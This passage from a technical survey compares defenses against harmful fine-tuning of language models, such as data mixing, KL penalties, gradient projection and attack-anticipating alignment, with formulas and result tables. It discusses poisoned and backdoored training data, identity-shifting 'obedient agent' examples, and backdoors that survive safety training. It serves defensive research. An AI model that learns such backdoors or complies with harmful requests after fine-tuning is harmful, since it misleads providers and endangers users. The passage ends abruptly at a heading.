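where $\bar{L}_{\text{mis}}$ is its average loss under the misaligned models, $L_{\text{aligned}}$ its loss under the aligned model and $\varepsilon$ a small constant that stops very low losses from dominating the ranking. A high score marks an answer that the aligned model finds natural and the misaligned ones don't. Many of the top answers were refusals, which Kaczér and colleagues removed because they made the fine-tuned model less coherent.

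The experiments compared mixing in safety examples with three other defenses. A KL penalty limits changes to the model's output probabilities, and LDIFS limits changes to its internal activations. The third defense uses a persona vector, a direction in the model's activations associated with "evil" answers. Adding this vector during training means the weights don't have to shift the activations in that direction to fit the bad data. The results for medical advice follow.

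| Defense | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| Random benign data | 4.4% | 52.0% |
| Interleaving++ | 1.5% | 52.4% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| LDIFS | 20.2% | 51.3% |
| Persona vector | 0.2% | 29.7% |

Across all four domains, Interleaving++ reduced broad misalignment by about 94% and the persona vector method reduced it by about 97%, though each figure comes from a single run. The KL penalty, another alternative to Interleaving++, prevented the model from learning arithmetic with swapped operators. In a reinforcement learning test on mathematics, the persona vector method cut accuracy from 91% to 38%.

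Interleaving++ did not reduce the model's bad medical advice. Kaczér and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a provider may not want a defense to interfere with what the customer is trying to teach. For an auditor it is a failure, because the violating examples still taught the model to give harmful advice. The low rate of misalignment on general questions may also be too optimistic, since mixing in good data can hide misalignment from the usual test questions, as Dubiński and colleagues found.

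### Whether safety data must grow with harmful data

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025) object in *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* that Lisa can't reduce the influence of individual harmful examples. Lisa therefore needs more safety data as the share of harmful data grows, and the provider doesn't know that share. In their tests on SST-2, Lisa's harmful score rose from 0.9% on clean data to 14.5% with 5% harmful data and 39.1% with 20%.

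Alssum and colleagues' results suggest that the number of safety examples matters less than this implies. When they cut the safety examples from 250 to 50, with 500 harmful examples in the GSM8K set, unsafe answers rose only from 2.3% to 3.5% under DER and from 1.8% to 3.1% under Lisa. Both methods can reuse a small safety set many times, so a provider can give the set more weight in training without collecting more examples, though the provider still has to guess how much weight is enough.

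Hu and colleagues' answer is the Bayesian Data Scheduler (BDS), which learns a weight for each of the customer's examples during fine-tuning. It turns raw weights $w_i$ into shares that add up to one:

$$\sigma_i = \frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_j e^{w_j}}$$

The model then takes a step on the safety data and the weighted customer data together. After that, BDS compares each example's loss $\ell_i$ with the weighted average and changes its weight in proportion to

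$$\sigma_i\left(\sum_k \sigma_k \ell_k - \ell_i\right)$$

BDS raises the weight of examples whose loss is below average and lowers the weight of those above it. Because the model keeps training on refusals, harmful answers remain improbable and have a high loss. Their weight therefore falls, so the model learns less from them and their loss stays high. The comparison with an average is essential. When Hu and colleagues removed it by using weights that didn't have to add up to one, all the weights fell, and the model learned little from the benign data either. BDS also adds random noise to each update, which makes the final weights a sample from a probability distribution instead of a single best estimate. This is why the method is called "Bayesian".

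With 1,000 customer examples and 1,000 safety examples, the harmful score was 1.1% when the customer data was clean, 1.2% when 10% of it was harmful, and 1.8% when all of it was harmful. With only 100 safety examples, the score stayed below 2% when 10% of the customer data was harmful. These are the best results of any method in this family.

At 100% harmful data, however, the scheduler had no benign examples to favor. It could only shift weight from one harmful example to another, which left their total weight unchanged, so the safety data itself must have produced much of the result.

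BDS also depends on violations conflicting with the safety data. Hu and colleagues report scores of around 1% against identity-shifting data like the "obedient agent" examples, so violations don't have to be overtly toxic for BDS to work. But an invented source or a flattering answer doesn't conflict with a refusal to explain bomb-making, so it may keep its full weight. A legitimate but unusual example could lose weight just because the model predicts it poorly.

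### Why refusals may leave a backdoor in place

A backdoor is meant to change the model's behavior only when the trigger is present, so added refusals that lack the trigger don't contradict it. The matched refusals in Souly and colleagues' poisoned datasets didn't stop their attacks. Refusals that included the trigger would contradict the backdoor directly, but the provider would have to know the trigger.

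Later safety training may not help either. Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which existing backdoors survived it. BDS might do better, because a triggered harmful answer is still improbable before the model has learned the trigger, so BDS could reduce that example's weight before then. This is a conjecture until someone tests BDS on triggered data.

### The range of contamination tested

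The table uses a margin of five percentage points above the same defense's result on clean data. The main experiments with GR-SAP and DataRx used clean task data, so they don't measure how much harmful customer data these methods can tolerate.

| Method and test | Lowest contamination tested | Highest contamination within the margin |
|---|---|---|
| SafeInstr, GSM8K (Alssum and colleagues) | 10% (500 examples) | Unknown without a clean run; 5.8% unsafe answers at 10% |
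| DER, GSM8K (Alssum and colleagues) | 10% (500) | 30% (1,500) |
| Lisa, GSM8K (Alssum and colleagues) | 10% (500) | 20% (1,000) |
| Lisa, SST-2 (Hu and colleagues) | 5% (50) | None |
| BDS, SST-2 (Hu and colleagues) | 5% (50) | 100% (1,000) |
| Interleaving++, medical advice (Kaczér and colleagues) | 100% (5,400) | 100% for general questions, compared with undefended clean training; none for medical questions |

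These results can change with the task. On SST-2, DER's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.7% on clean data to 5.9% with 10% harmful data, just outside the margin. All the poisoned runs simulate a customer's upload. Apart from the bad-advice tests, they measure only compliance with harmful requests.

The lack of deliberate tests below 5% matters a great deal for Lisa on SST-2. Lisa was well past the margin with 50 harmful examples, so its critical count could be anywhere from 1 to 50. The missing tests matter less for BDS, which stayed within the margin at every higher level.

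## Penalties and constraints that hold the model near its aligned state

Adding refusals to the data trains a model to refuse, but it doesn't directly limit how far the rest of the data can move the model. Other defenses limit this by penalizing changes in the model's outputs or by blocking certain changes to its weights. In several tests, these defenses kept harm near its starting level even when a quarter or half of the data was harmful. But they preserve whatever the starting model did, good or bad, and most of them check for damage only on harmful requests.

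### A fixed KL penalty

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and a fine-tuned model $\pi_\theta$, each giving a probability to every possible next token $v$, it is

$$\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as the fine-tuned model gives less probability to the tokens that the reference favors. A penalized loss adds it to the ordinary SFT loss:

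$$L = (1-\beta)\,L_{\text{SFT}} + \beta\,L_{\text{KL}}$$

A larger $\beta$ holds the model closer to the reference. Suppose the training data answers a certain prompt with distribution $q$. Apart from a constant, the two terms then add up to

$$-\sum_v \left[(1-\beta)\,q(v) + \beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\right]\log \pi_\theta(v)$$

which is smallest when $\pi_\theta = (1-\beta)\,q + \beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best-fitting model is simply a weighted average of the data and the reference.

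If the training data always contains an answer to a harmful request and the reference model answers it 1% of the time, the average with weight $\beta$ on the reference is about 11% compliance at $\beta = 0.9$ and about 90% at $\beta = 0.1$. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) tested both weights on two small models, using only 300 harmful pairs. The attack success rate (ASR) was 9.3% and 6.7% with the strong penalty and above 89% with the weak one. The calculation ignores how models generalize between prompts, so the close match may be partly luck.

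The same average applies to anything useful the customer wants to teach. If a company trains a model to answer in a format that the reference uses 1% of the time, a penalty with $\beta = 0.9$ holds that format to about 11% of answers. The loss penalizes harmful and wanted changes alike, which would explain why Kaczér and colleagues' KL penalty also blocked harmless arithmetic with swapped operators.

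### Protecting the first few tokens

Constrained SFT, introduced in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), limits changes to the start of an answer more than to the rest, because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens. The difference between an aligned model and its unaligned base fades as the answer gets longer. An aligned model might begin with "I can't help with that", and the rest of the refusal follows. If fine-tuning teaches it to begin with "Sure, here is", the later tokens offer little protection.

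Let $r_t$ be the probability of the training token at position $t$ under the fine-tuned model, divided by its probability under the aligned reference. Constrained SFT minimizes

$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{b_t}\,\log \sigma\!\left(b_t \log r_t\right)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $b_t$ sets how strongly the method restrains position $t$. Differentiating this shows that each token's ordinary SFT gradient gets multiplied by

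$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + r_t^{\,b_t}}$$

At the start of training $r_t = 1$ and $w_t = 1$, so the model learns exactly as it would under SFT. As the token becomes more probable, $w_t$ shrinks. Once the token's probability has tripled, $w_t$ is 0.2 with $b_t = 2$ but still about 0.95 with $b_t = 0.1$. Using a large $b_t$ for the first tokens and a small one afterwards therefore makes it hard for the model to learn a new opening, while still letting it learn new content easily.

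In tests by Goel and colleagues, ordinary SFT on 300 harmful pairs raised the ASR of five models to about 97%, while constrained SFT kept it between 4.3% and 14.0%. For Qwen2.5-3B, protection weakened sharply at higher learning rates. It was also much weaker against a backdoor. After training on 150 triggered harmful answers and 150 refusals without the trigger, four of the five constrained models complied with 21% to 46% of triggered requests. (The fifth hardly learned the backdoor even without a defense.)

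*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) protects particular tokens instead of positions. It compares the probabilities that an aligned model and its base version give to each token on harmful questions, and selects the 50 tokens with the largest differences. This may protect a refusal that comes later in an answer. But the selection still depends on harmful questions, so nothing in the method favors words that matter for honesty or for admitting uncertainty.

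### Adjusting the penalty to the risk

Goel and colleagues' own method, adaptive regularization, changes the KL weight from batch to batch. A safety critic gives each batch a risk score $s_t$ between 0 and 1, and the weight is

$$\beta_t = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max} - \beta_{\min})\,s_t$$

with $\beta_{\min} = 0.1$ and $\beta_{\max} = 0.9$. The SFT loss gets the remaining weight, $1 - \beta_t$. On a batch with no apparent risk, the SFT loss therefore counts nine times as much as the penalty, and on the riskiest batch the penalty counts nine times as much as the SFT loss.

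They built two critics. One is a linear classifier that uses the reference model's activations at the end of the prompt. The other is a separate language model that scores answers from both the reference model and the model being trained. The two led to almost identical attack success rates.

When all the data is harmful, the risk score stays high, so adaptive regularization acts almost like a fixed penalty of 0.9. It gave ASRs of 9.1% and 6.7% on two models, compared with 9.3% and 6.7% for the fixed penalty. Any advantage should appear on mixed data, where harmless batches can train under a light penalty.

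For that test, Goel and colleagues mixed harmful examples into Alpaca at ratios from 1% to 9%. The table gives the ASR at 1% and 9%.

| Model | SFT, 1% | SFT, 9% | Constrained SFT, 1% | Constrained SFT, 9% | Adaptive, 1% | Adaptive, 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 69.7% | 63.3% | 7.3% | 6.7% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.3% | 86.3% | 7.2% | 7.0% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 72.3% | 83.3% | 7.6% | 8.7% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
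| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.3% | 87.7% | 6.7% | 5.3% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 87.3% | 94.8% | 7.3% | 11.7% | 5.0% | 6.7% |

The adaptive method's ASR stayed between 1.0% and 9.0% across all five ratios. Its win rate on ordinary instructions was never more than six points below that of undefended SFT.

These results are among the few near the contamination levels an audit deals with. The undefended models were about as unsafe at 1% contamination as at 9%, so most of the damage happens below 1%, at least with this recipe of 20 epochs and a fairly high learning rate. With the adaptive method, the attack success rate (ASR) did not rise steadily with contamination.

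The table is a poor basis for a threshold, for several reasons. Goel and colleagues give the harmful ratio but not the size of the set, so 1% could mean ten examples or several hundred. They also report no run on clean Alpaca, so $H(0)$ is unknown. At low contamination, the way the critic scores a batch also matters. If the critic averages over the eight examples in a batch, one clearly harmful example raises the KL weight only from 0.1 to 0.2.

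For Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, the adaptive result is exactly 4.00 points below the constrained SFT result in 14 of 15 comparisons. Separate training runs would almost never differ so regularly, and the discussion of the results doesn't mention the pattern. Someone needs to repeat the experiment before an auditor relies on either set of figures.

Adaptive regularization did better than constrained SFT against the backdoor, with 4% to 18% compliance on triggered requests in the same four models. This is probably because the trigger was attached to a harmful request, which the critic could still detect. A trigger attached to a harmless request, like the one that made GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German, would give the critic little evidence of harm.

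### Blocking harmful directions

Gradient methods work on the individual training step. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, compute two gradients at each step, $g_{\text{user}}$ from the customer's data and $g_{\text{align}}$ from a small set of safety examples. If the two conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative, SafeGrad removes the conflicting part:

$$g'_{\text{user}} = g_{\text{user}} - \frac{g_{\text{user}} \cdot g_{\text{align}}}{\lVert g_{\text{align}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{align}}$$

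It then adds the safety gradient, multiplied by a weight $\rho$.

A model with only two weights makes this easier to see. Let the first weight control how firmly the model refuses harmful requests, and let the second control everything else the customer's data teaches. The customer's data proposes the step $(-3, 4)$, which weakens refusals by 3 and teaches 4 units of everything else. The safety data proposes $(1, 0)$. (Steps point in the opposite direction to gradients, but the formula works the same way for both.)

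Adding the two steps with equal weight gives $(-2, 4)$, so refusals still weaken. The provider would need to give the safety step three times the weight just to break even, and more if the data contained more harmful examples. SafeGrad avoids having to guess. The dot product is $-3$, so the formula turns the customer's step into

$$(-3, 4) - (-3)\,(1, 0) = (0, 4)$$

and adding the safety step gives $(1, 4)$. If the customer's step had been $(-30, 4)$, the result would have been the same.

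This explains why the harmful score barely depended on the harmful ratio in Yi and colleagues' main test, which used Gemma-3-4B and 1,000 examples based on SST-2. The score was 3.3% with 50 harmful examples and 4.2% with 250, compared with 34.9% and 53.8% for SFT. They report no run on clean data, but a score below 5% can't be more than five points above the clean result. The method therefore stayed within the five-point margin used earlier for data mixing at every level they tested, up to 250 harmful examples.

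The safety gradient comes from a KL penalty that pulls the model toward the reference model's full probability distribution on the safety prompts. With ten safety examples, the penalty gave a harmful score of 4.6%, compared with 31.5% for training on the text of the safe answers. The full method used nearly four times as much GPU memory and time as supervised fine-tuning.

The projection is exact only for a very small step along the estimated gradients. SafeGrad estimates both gradients from batches of ten examples, and the optimizer, AdamW, then rescales the update separately for each weight, so the actual step can still weaken refusals a little.

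*AsFT* (2025) uses a fixed direction in weight space instead of a new gradient at each step. One way to estimate such a direction is to subtract the weights of the base model from those of the aligned model,

$$V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

as *CSULoRA* (2026) does for a repair after fine-tuning. AsFT then penalizes the part of the LoRA update that is at right angles to the alignment direction. In the two-weight example, with $(1, 0)$ as that direction, it would penalize the 4 that SafeGrad keeps. This makes sense if most departures from the alignment direction are dangerous, which is the idea behind AsFT's "narrow safety basin". It can also prevent useful learning. In one comparison with half the data harmful, a model trained with AsFT solved 14% of GSM8K problems, and one trained with plain SFT solved 63%.

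That comparison comes from Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, who also tested SaLoRA. In their version, SaLoRA computes a safety direction from safety examples in advance and removes it from every gradient. The steps $(-3, 4)$ and $(3, 4)$ would both become $(0, 4)$, so training couldn't make refusals firmer either. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, describe the method instead as a fixed safety module added to the model, along with a special starting point for the LoRA weights. The poor results that Entesari and Fazlyab report for SaLoRA may therefore be weak evidence about the original method.

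### Limiting how many safety examples get worse

Most penalties control average damage over a safety set. Entesari and Fazlyab argue that an average can hide severe failures, and limit the number of failures instead. For each safety example $i$, with prompt $\tilde{x}_i$ and safe answer $\tilde{y}_i$, they define the degradation as

$$\Delta_i = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tilde{y}_i \mid \tilde{x}_i) - \log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y}_i \mid \tilde{x}_i)$$

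A degradation of 0.1 means that the safe answer has become about 10% less probable. Their chance constraint is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\{\Delta_i > \tau\} \le \alpha$$

where $n$ is the number of safety examples and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals one if the condition in braces holds and zero otherwise. At most a share $\alpha$ of the safety examples may degrade by more than $\tau$.

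A constructed case proves that a limit on average degradation can miss severe degradation on some safety examples. Suppose a provider allows an average degradation of 0.1. If 95% of the safety examples don't change and 5% degrade by 2, the average is 0.1 and the provider sees no problem. Yet on one prompt in twenty, the safe answer has become more than seven times less probable. The same construction works whenever the allowed average $\mu$ is greater than $\alpha\tau$.

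That condition matters because a strict enough average does control the failures. If no examples improved and more than a share $\alpha$ of them degraded by more than $\tau$, the average degradation would exceed $\alpha\tau$. The proof is therefore an argument against loose averages and averages in which improvements on easy prompts cancel out damage on hard ones.

Training can't use the indicator directly because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Entesari and Fazlyab replace it with a ramp that is never smaller:

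$$g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\bigl(1 + \gamma(\Delta_i - \tau),\,0\bigr) - \alpha \le 0$$

Any model that meets this condition also meets the original constraint. The main experiments use $\tau = 0.1$, $\gamma = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, which reduces the ramp to $\max(10\Delta_i, 0)$. The condition then requires the average of $\max(\Delta_i, 0)$ to be at most 0.005. In practice, the method still limits an average, but the limit is very strict and improvements can't offset damage. It also gives the same weight to every example that gets worse, whether slightly or severely. The alternative exponential function would concentrate on the worst cases.

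To stay within the limit, the method changes the ordinary training step $d_0$ as little as possible:

$$d = d_0 - \lambda\,\nabla g, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(\frac{\nabla g \cdot d_0 + \kappa g}{\lVert \nabla g\rVert^2},\,0\right)$$

$\kappa$ sets how quickly the model may approach the limit. In the two-weight example, $d_0 = (-3, 4)$, and $\nabla g = (-1, 0)$ because $g$ rises as refusals weaken. At the limit, $g = 0$, so $\lambda = 3$ and the step becomes $(0, 4)$, as with SafeGrad before it adds the safety step. If the model is well inside the limit, with $\kappa g = -2$, then $\lambda = 1$ and the method allows $(-2, 4)$. If the model has gone past the limit, with $\kappa g = 1$, the step is $(1, 4)$, which strengthens refusals again. The guarantee requires exact values of $g$ and its gradient. In the experiments, these were estimated from ten safety examples at a time, so the model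 could still cross the limit.

Setting $\alpha = 0.05$ allows 5% of the *safety examples* to become worse, or 250 of the 5,000 used here. This is not a 5% audit threshold, because it places no limit on violations in the training data, half of which was harmful in the main experiments. Changing $\alpha$ also had little effect on the harmful score, which stayed between 30% and 32% and didn't rise steadily when Entesari and Fazlyab varied $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.2 on SST-2.

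### What the reference and the safety set leave out

All these methods assume that the reference model already follows the principles in question, but in Entesari and Fazlyab's experiments it often didn't. The table shows harmful scores before their alignment training, after it, and after fine-tuning with their method on SST-2 data that was half harmful.

| Model | Released model | Aligned reference | After constrained fine-tuning |
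|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 43.0% | 35.0% | 34.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 43.4% | 54.6% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 78.6% | 77.6% |

The method worked as intended, since fine-tuning added no measurable harm. But the alignment training, which used BeaverTails answers labeled as safe, had already made two of the three models worse. A Llama model with a harmful score of 78% is unfit for release, even if fine-tuning caused little of that harm.

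A penalty can also limit improvement. In Goel and colleagues' backdoor test, the 150 matched refusals reduced Qwen2.5-3B's compliance with ordinary harmful requests from 18.9% to 2.7% under plain SFT, but only to 12.7% under adaptive regularization, presumably because the critic rated these requests as risky, which kept the model close to its original, less safe behavior. This is a serious drawback for a developer's own post-training, which is often meant to correct the previous checkpoint. If that checkpoint flatters users, a penalty for moving away from it makes the flattery harder to remove.

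SafeGrad and the chance constraint can miss damage that the safety examples don't cover. In these tests, those examples taught the model to handle harmful requests safely. In the two-weight example, the 4 units of "everything else" could be better arithmetic or a habit of inventing sources. SafeGrad keeps all 4 either way, because neither change conflicts with a refusal. Entesari and Fazlyab list the fixed safety set as a limitation.

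Adaptive regularization likewise depends on what its critic can recognize. After training on 100 "obedient agent" examples, which contain nothing overtly harmful, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 16.0% of harmful requests under the adaptive method and 22.8% under SFT, up from 3.4% before training. Fine-tuning on GSM8K, a harmless dataset, also raised Phi-3.5-mini's ASR from about 1% to 19.0% with the adaptive method and 29.0% without it. In both cases, a low risk score would have left the KL weight near its minimum.

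A provider could extend the safety set with examples for each principle, such as honest citations or disagreement with a mistaken user. The experiments described here all simulate a customer's upload and measure compliance with harmful requests, so they don't test this. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest replacing the fixed examples with a reward model that scores the model's own answers during training, which could cover more principles. But if the reward model reliably recognized invented sources or flattery, the provider could also use it to search the training data for them before the run.

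## Alignment training that anticipates harmful updates

Safety examples and penalties protect only the run in which the provider applies them. Other defenses prepare the model once, before any customer's data arrives, so that later harmful updates have less effect. In one test, a model prepared this way was almost as safe after training on 1,000 examples, 250 of them harmful, as after training on no harmful ones, although it also needed protection during fine-tuning. Most of these methods simulate an attack, and their protection weakens when the real training moves the weights further than the simulation did or uses different data.

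### Vaccine and Booster

Vaccine is based on the idea that harmful fine-tuning damages alignment by shifting the model's hidden embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text inside the model. It therefore trains the model to keep refusing after such a shift. In the version Akram and colleagues describe, one training step goes as follows.

1. Run the model on a harmful request paired with a refusal, and compute the gradient $g_l$ of the loss with respect to the output $h_l$ of each attention layer $l$.
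2. Shift each output by a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

$$\tilde{h}_l = h_l + \rho\,\frac{g_l}{\lVert g_l\rVert}$$

3. Compute the loss again with the shifted outputs, and update the weights to lower it.

Vaccine needs no harmful answers, so it doesn't depend on predicting their content, but it does assume that harmful fine-tuning will shift the embeddings by no more than about $\rho$. A larger $\rho$ covers a larger shift but makes refusals harder to learn during alignment.

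Booster simulates an attack on the weights instead, and for this it needs a set of harmful requests with harmful answers. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\left[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - L_{\text{harm}}\!\left(\theta - \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\rVert}\right)\right]$$

where $L_{\text{align}}$ is the loss on refusals and $L_{\text{harm}}$ the loss on harmful answers. The bracket is the drop in harmful loss that an attacker would get from one step of length $\epsilon$. To reduce it, Booster computes the harmful gradient $g_h$, takes the harmful step, computes the gradient again as $\tilde{g}_h$ and then restores the original weights. It adds $\lambda(g_h - \tilde{g}_h)$ to the ordinary safety gradient. This treats the simulated step as fixed, which avoids the cost of second derivatives.

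For a small $\epsilon$, the bracket is roughly $\epsilon\lVert\nabla L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\rVert$, so Booster mainly makes the harmful gradient smaller. Suppose two models refuse equally well, but one harmful step would lower the harmful loss by 0.4 in the first and 0.05 in the second. Booster favors the second. A model that already gave harmful answers fluently would also have a small bracket, because it would have little left to learn from an attack, but the alignment loss rules that model out.

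Akram and colleagues combined the two methods in VaccineBooster. Each training step computes Booster's correction, restores the weights, computes the safety gradient under Vaccine's shifted embeddings, and adds the correction and the gradient together. This takes about four times as much computation as ordinary alignment, but the alignment is done only once.

Akram and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B for three epochs with Vaccine, Booster or a combination of the two, then fine-tuned each model for one epoch on 500 harmful examples. Every model refused all ten test prompts before the attack. Afterwards, the Booster model refused five, the Vaccine model three and the combined model two. But the combined model had the lowest average score from OpenAI's moderation tool, at 0.315, against 0.401 for Booster and 0.411 for Vaccine. Akram and colleagues suggest that Vaccine's shifts mainly affect what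 the model writes, while Booster mainly preserves explicit refusals. That is plausible, but the evidence is very weak, because the combined model refused four prompts instead of two in a second run. The experiment also had no clean run and no undefended model, so it can't show how much contamination any of the three methods tolerates.

### Antibody

*Antibody* reports the best sweep over harmful ratios in this family. One part of the method acts during alignment and another during fine-tuning.

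The alignment part looks for weights around which the harmful loss is flat. It measures sharpness as the largest drop in harmful loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

$$L_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) = L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \min_{\lVert\phi - \theta\rVert \le \rho} L_{\text{harm}}(\phi)$$

Antibody estimates the minimum with a single gradient step, which turns this expression into Booster's bracket. What differs is the weight on the penalty. Booster keeps it constant, while Antibody recalculates it at each step:

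$$\lambda_t = \max\left(0,\; \xi - \frac{\nabla L_{\text{sharp}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{align}}}{\lVert\nabla L_{\text{sharp}}\rVert^2}\right)$$

With $\xi = 5$, the penalty's weight falls below 5 when the safety training already flattens the harmful loss and rises above 5 when that training works against flatness.

During fine-tuning, Antibody gives each of the customer's examples a weight. For a prompt $x_i$ with target answer $y_i$, it compares the probability of that answer with the probability of a generic refusal $y_r$:

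$$w_i \propto \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x_i)}$$

The weights in a batch add up to one. If one example's target is 20 times as probable as a refusal and another's is a fifth as probable, the first gets 99% of their combined weight. An aligned model should assign a higher probability to a refusal than to a harmful answer, so harmful examples get little weight.

Fine-tuning could gradually degrade these weights by making refusals less likely. Antibody therefore adds another loss during alignment that trains the model to give generic refusals to harmful requests even after a simulated harmful step.

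Antibody tests its defense on Llama-2-7B, training with LoRA for 20 epochs on sets of 1,000 examples made up of GSM8K problems and BeaverTails pairs. The table gives the harmful score (HS) on 699 new harmful requests, averaged over three runs.

| Alignment method | Clean data | 5% harmful | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 2.1% | 10.7% | 15.6% | 19.1% | 23.9% | 27.9% |
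| Vaccine | 1.3% | 7.2% | 13.1% | 19.6% | 23.6% | 29.3% |
| Booster | 1.4% | 1.8% | 2.9% | 5.1% | 9.1% | 13.5% |
| Antibody | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

With the five-point margin used for data mixing, Antibody tolerated all 250 harmful examples, so the sweep never reached its critical count. Booster tolerated 150 but not 200. Vaccine was outside the margin at 50, so its critical count could be anywhere from 1 to 50. The Vaccine and Booster results come from a competing team, which may not have tuned them as well as their own designers would. In some other tests, both did worse than no defense.

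Much of Antibody's success comes from the weights it assigns during fine-tuning. With 20% harmful data, flattening the harmful loss reduced the harmful score from 23.9% to 13.0%. Booster alone reached 9.1%, even though its objective is nearly the same. Adding the weights to Antibody's flattening lowered the score to 4.4%, and adding the refusal loss lowered it to 1.2%. So a provider can't get this tolerance by preparing the model once and then fine-tuning it in the usual way. Antibody also lengthened each fine-tuning run from 0.26 to 0.46 hours and alignment from one hour to 5.8 hours.

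### The size of the fine-tuning set

Every set in the sweep had 1,000 examples. Antibody also varied the size of the set while keeping the harmful share at 20%. The next table gives its results for Booster, with the number of training steps calculated from the batch size of 16.

| Examples in set | Harmful examples | Training steps (approximate) | Booster's HS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 625 | 1.6% |
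| 1,000 | 200 | 1,250 | 9.1% |
| 1,500 | 300 | 1,875 | 31.8% |
| 2,000 | 400 | 2,500 | 39.5% |
| 2,500 | 500 | 3,125 | 44.5% |

An auditor who concluded from the smallest set that Booster tolerates 20% harmful data would be badly wrong about the largest. A smaller percentage isn't necessarily safer either. One hundred harmful examples led to a harmful score of 1.6% in a set of 500, where they made up 20% of the data, and 2.9% in a set of 1,000, where they made up 10%. That difference is small enough to be chance, but it gives no sign that the extra clean data helped.

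The number of harmful examples is probably only part of the explanation. In sets of 1,000, going from 200 to 250 harmful examples raised Booster's score by 4.4 points. Going from 250 in a set of 1,000 to 300 in a set of 1,500 raised it by 18.3 points. The second change also made the run 50% longer, which gave the weights more time to move away from the region that alignment had made flat.

A rough calculation suggests that region may be small. Antibody and VaccineBooster both simulate a harmful step of length 0.1. Akram and colleagues attach LoRA matrices of rank 32 to three parts of each attention layer in Llama-2-7B, which adds about 25 million trainable weights. The AdamW optimizer can move each weight by roughly the learning rate in one step. At Antibody's learning rate of 0.00001, a step can be up to about 0.05 long, so two steps could cover the simulated distance. Most real steps are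 shorter and partly cancel each other out, but a run of 1,250 steps could still end far outside the region.

Antibody's refusal loss doesn't solve this by itself. In Antibody's experiments, adding that loss to Booster lowered the harmful score from 9.1% to 5.3% with 1,000 examples but raised it from 44.5% to 48.5% with 2,500. With larger sets, Antibody would have to rely mainly on the weights it gives to examples during fine-tuning.

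### RepNoise, TAR and longer simulated attacks

Two earlier methods tried to prepare models for stronger attacks. RepNoise, from 2024, trains the model to make its internal representations of harmful text look like random noise, in order to remove harmful information that fine-tuning could otherwise recover. The training can only remove knowledge that its harmful examples cover.

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) simulates a whole attack instead of a single step. An inner loop fine-tunes the model on harmful data for many steps, and an outer loop changes the starting weights so that the attack achieves less. Because TAR runs a new simulated attack for every outer step, simulating longer attacks quickly takes too much compute.

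Patcher, which *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduced in June, reduces this cost by reusing each attack. It alternates between two stages:

1. **Attack.** Copy the model and train the copy on harmful examples for 300 steps. The difference between its weights and the original ones is the attack vector $\delta$.
2. **Defense.** Keep $\delta$ fixed and train the original model for 1,000 steps to give safe answers both with and without the attack vector:

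$$L_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \alpha\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

The main experiments use $\alpha = 0.5$ and repeat the two stages 15 times. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gave the strongest protection but could make the model's answers incoherent. Alignment with Patcher took 2.25 hours, compared with one hour for ordinary alignment.

Patcher's designers support longer simulations with a bound on the error in the defense gradient. They compare the gradient that Patcher uses with the one that would best prepare the model for the real attack. If the real attack takes $T$ steps and the simulated one is $s$ steps shorter, then for a small learning rate $\eta$ the relative error is at most about

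$$\eta M_- T + \eta\, G M_+ s$$

$M_-$ and $M_+$ limit how fast the harmful and safe gradients can change, and $G$ limits the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. A longer simulation reduces $s$ and so shrinks the second term. The first term remains and grows with the length of the real attack, so even a perfectly matched simulation gives a weaker guarantee against a longer attack. The proof also assumes that both attacks use the same harmful data and learning rate. The proof supports lengthening the simulation but doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety.

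The experiments support this up to a point. Protection was weak with 50 simulated steps and improved quickly up to 300, but further steps helped less. Patcher's designers suggest that simulated attacks diverge from real ones when the two use different data. Reusing the same vector for too long also weakened protection. The attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, was 8.8% when each vector was used for 200 steps, 11.0% for 500, and 18.2% for the 1,000 steps used in the main experiments.

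### How much Patcher tolerates

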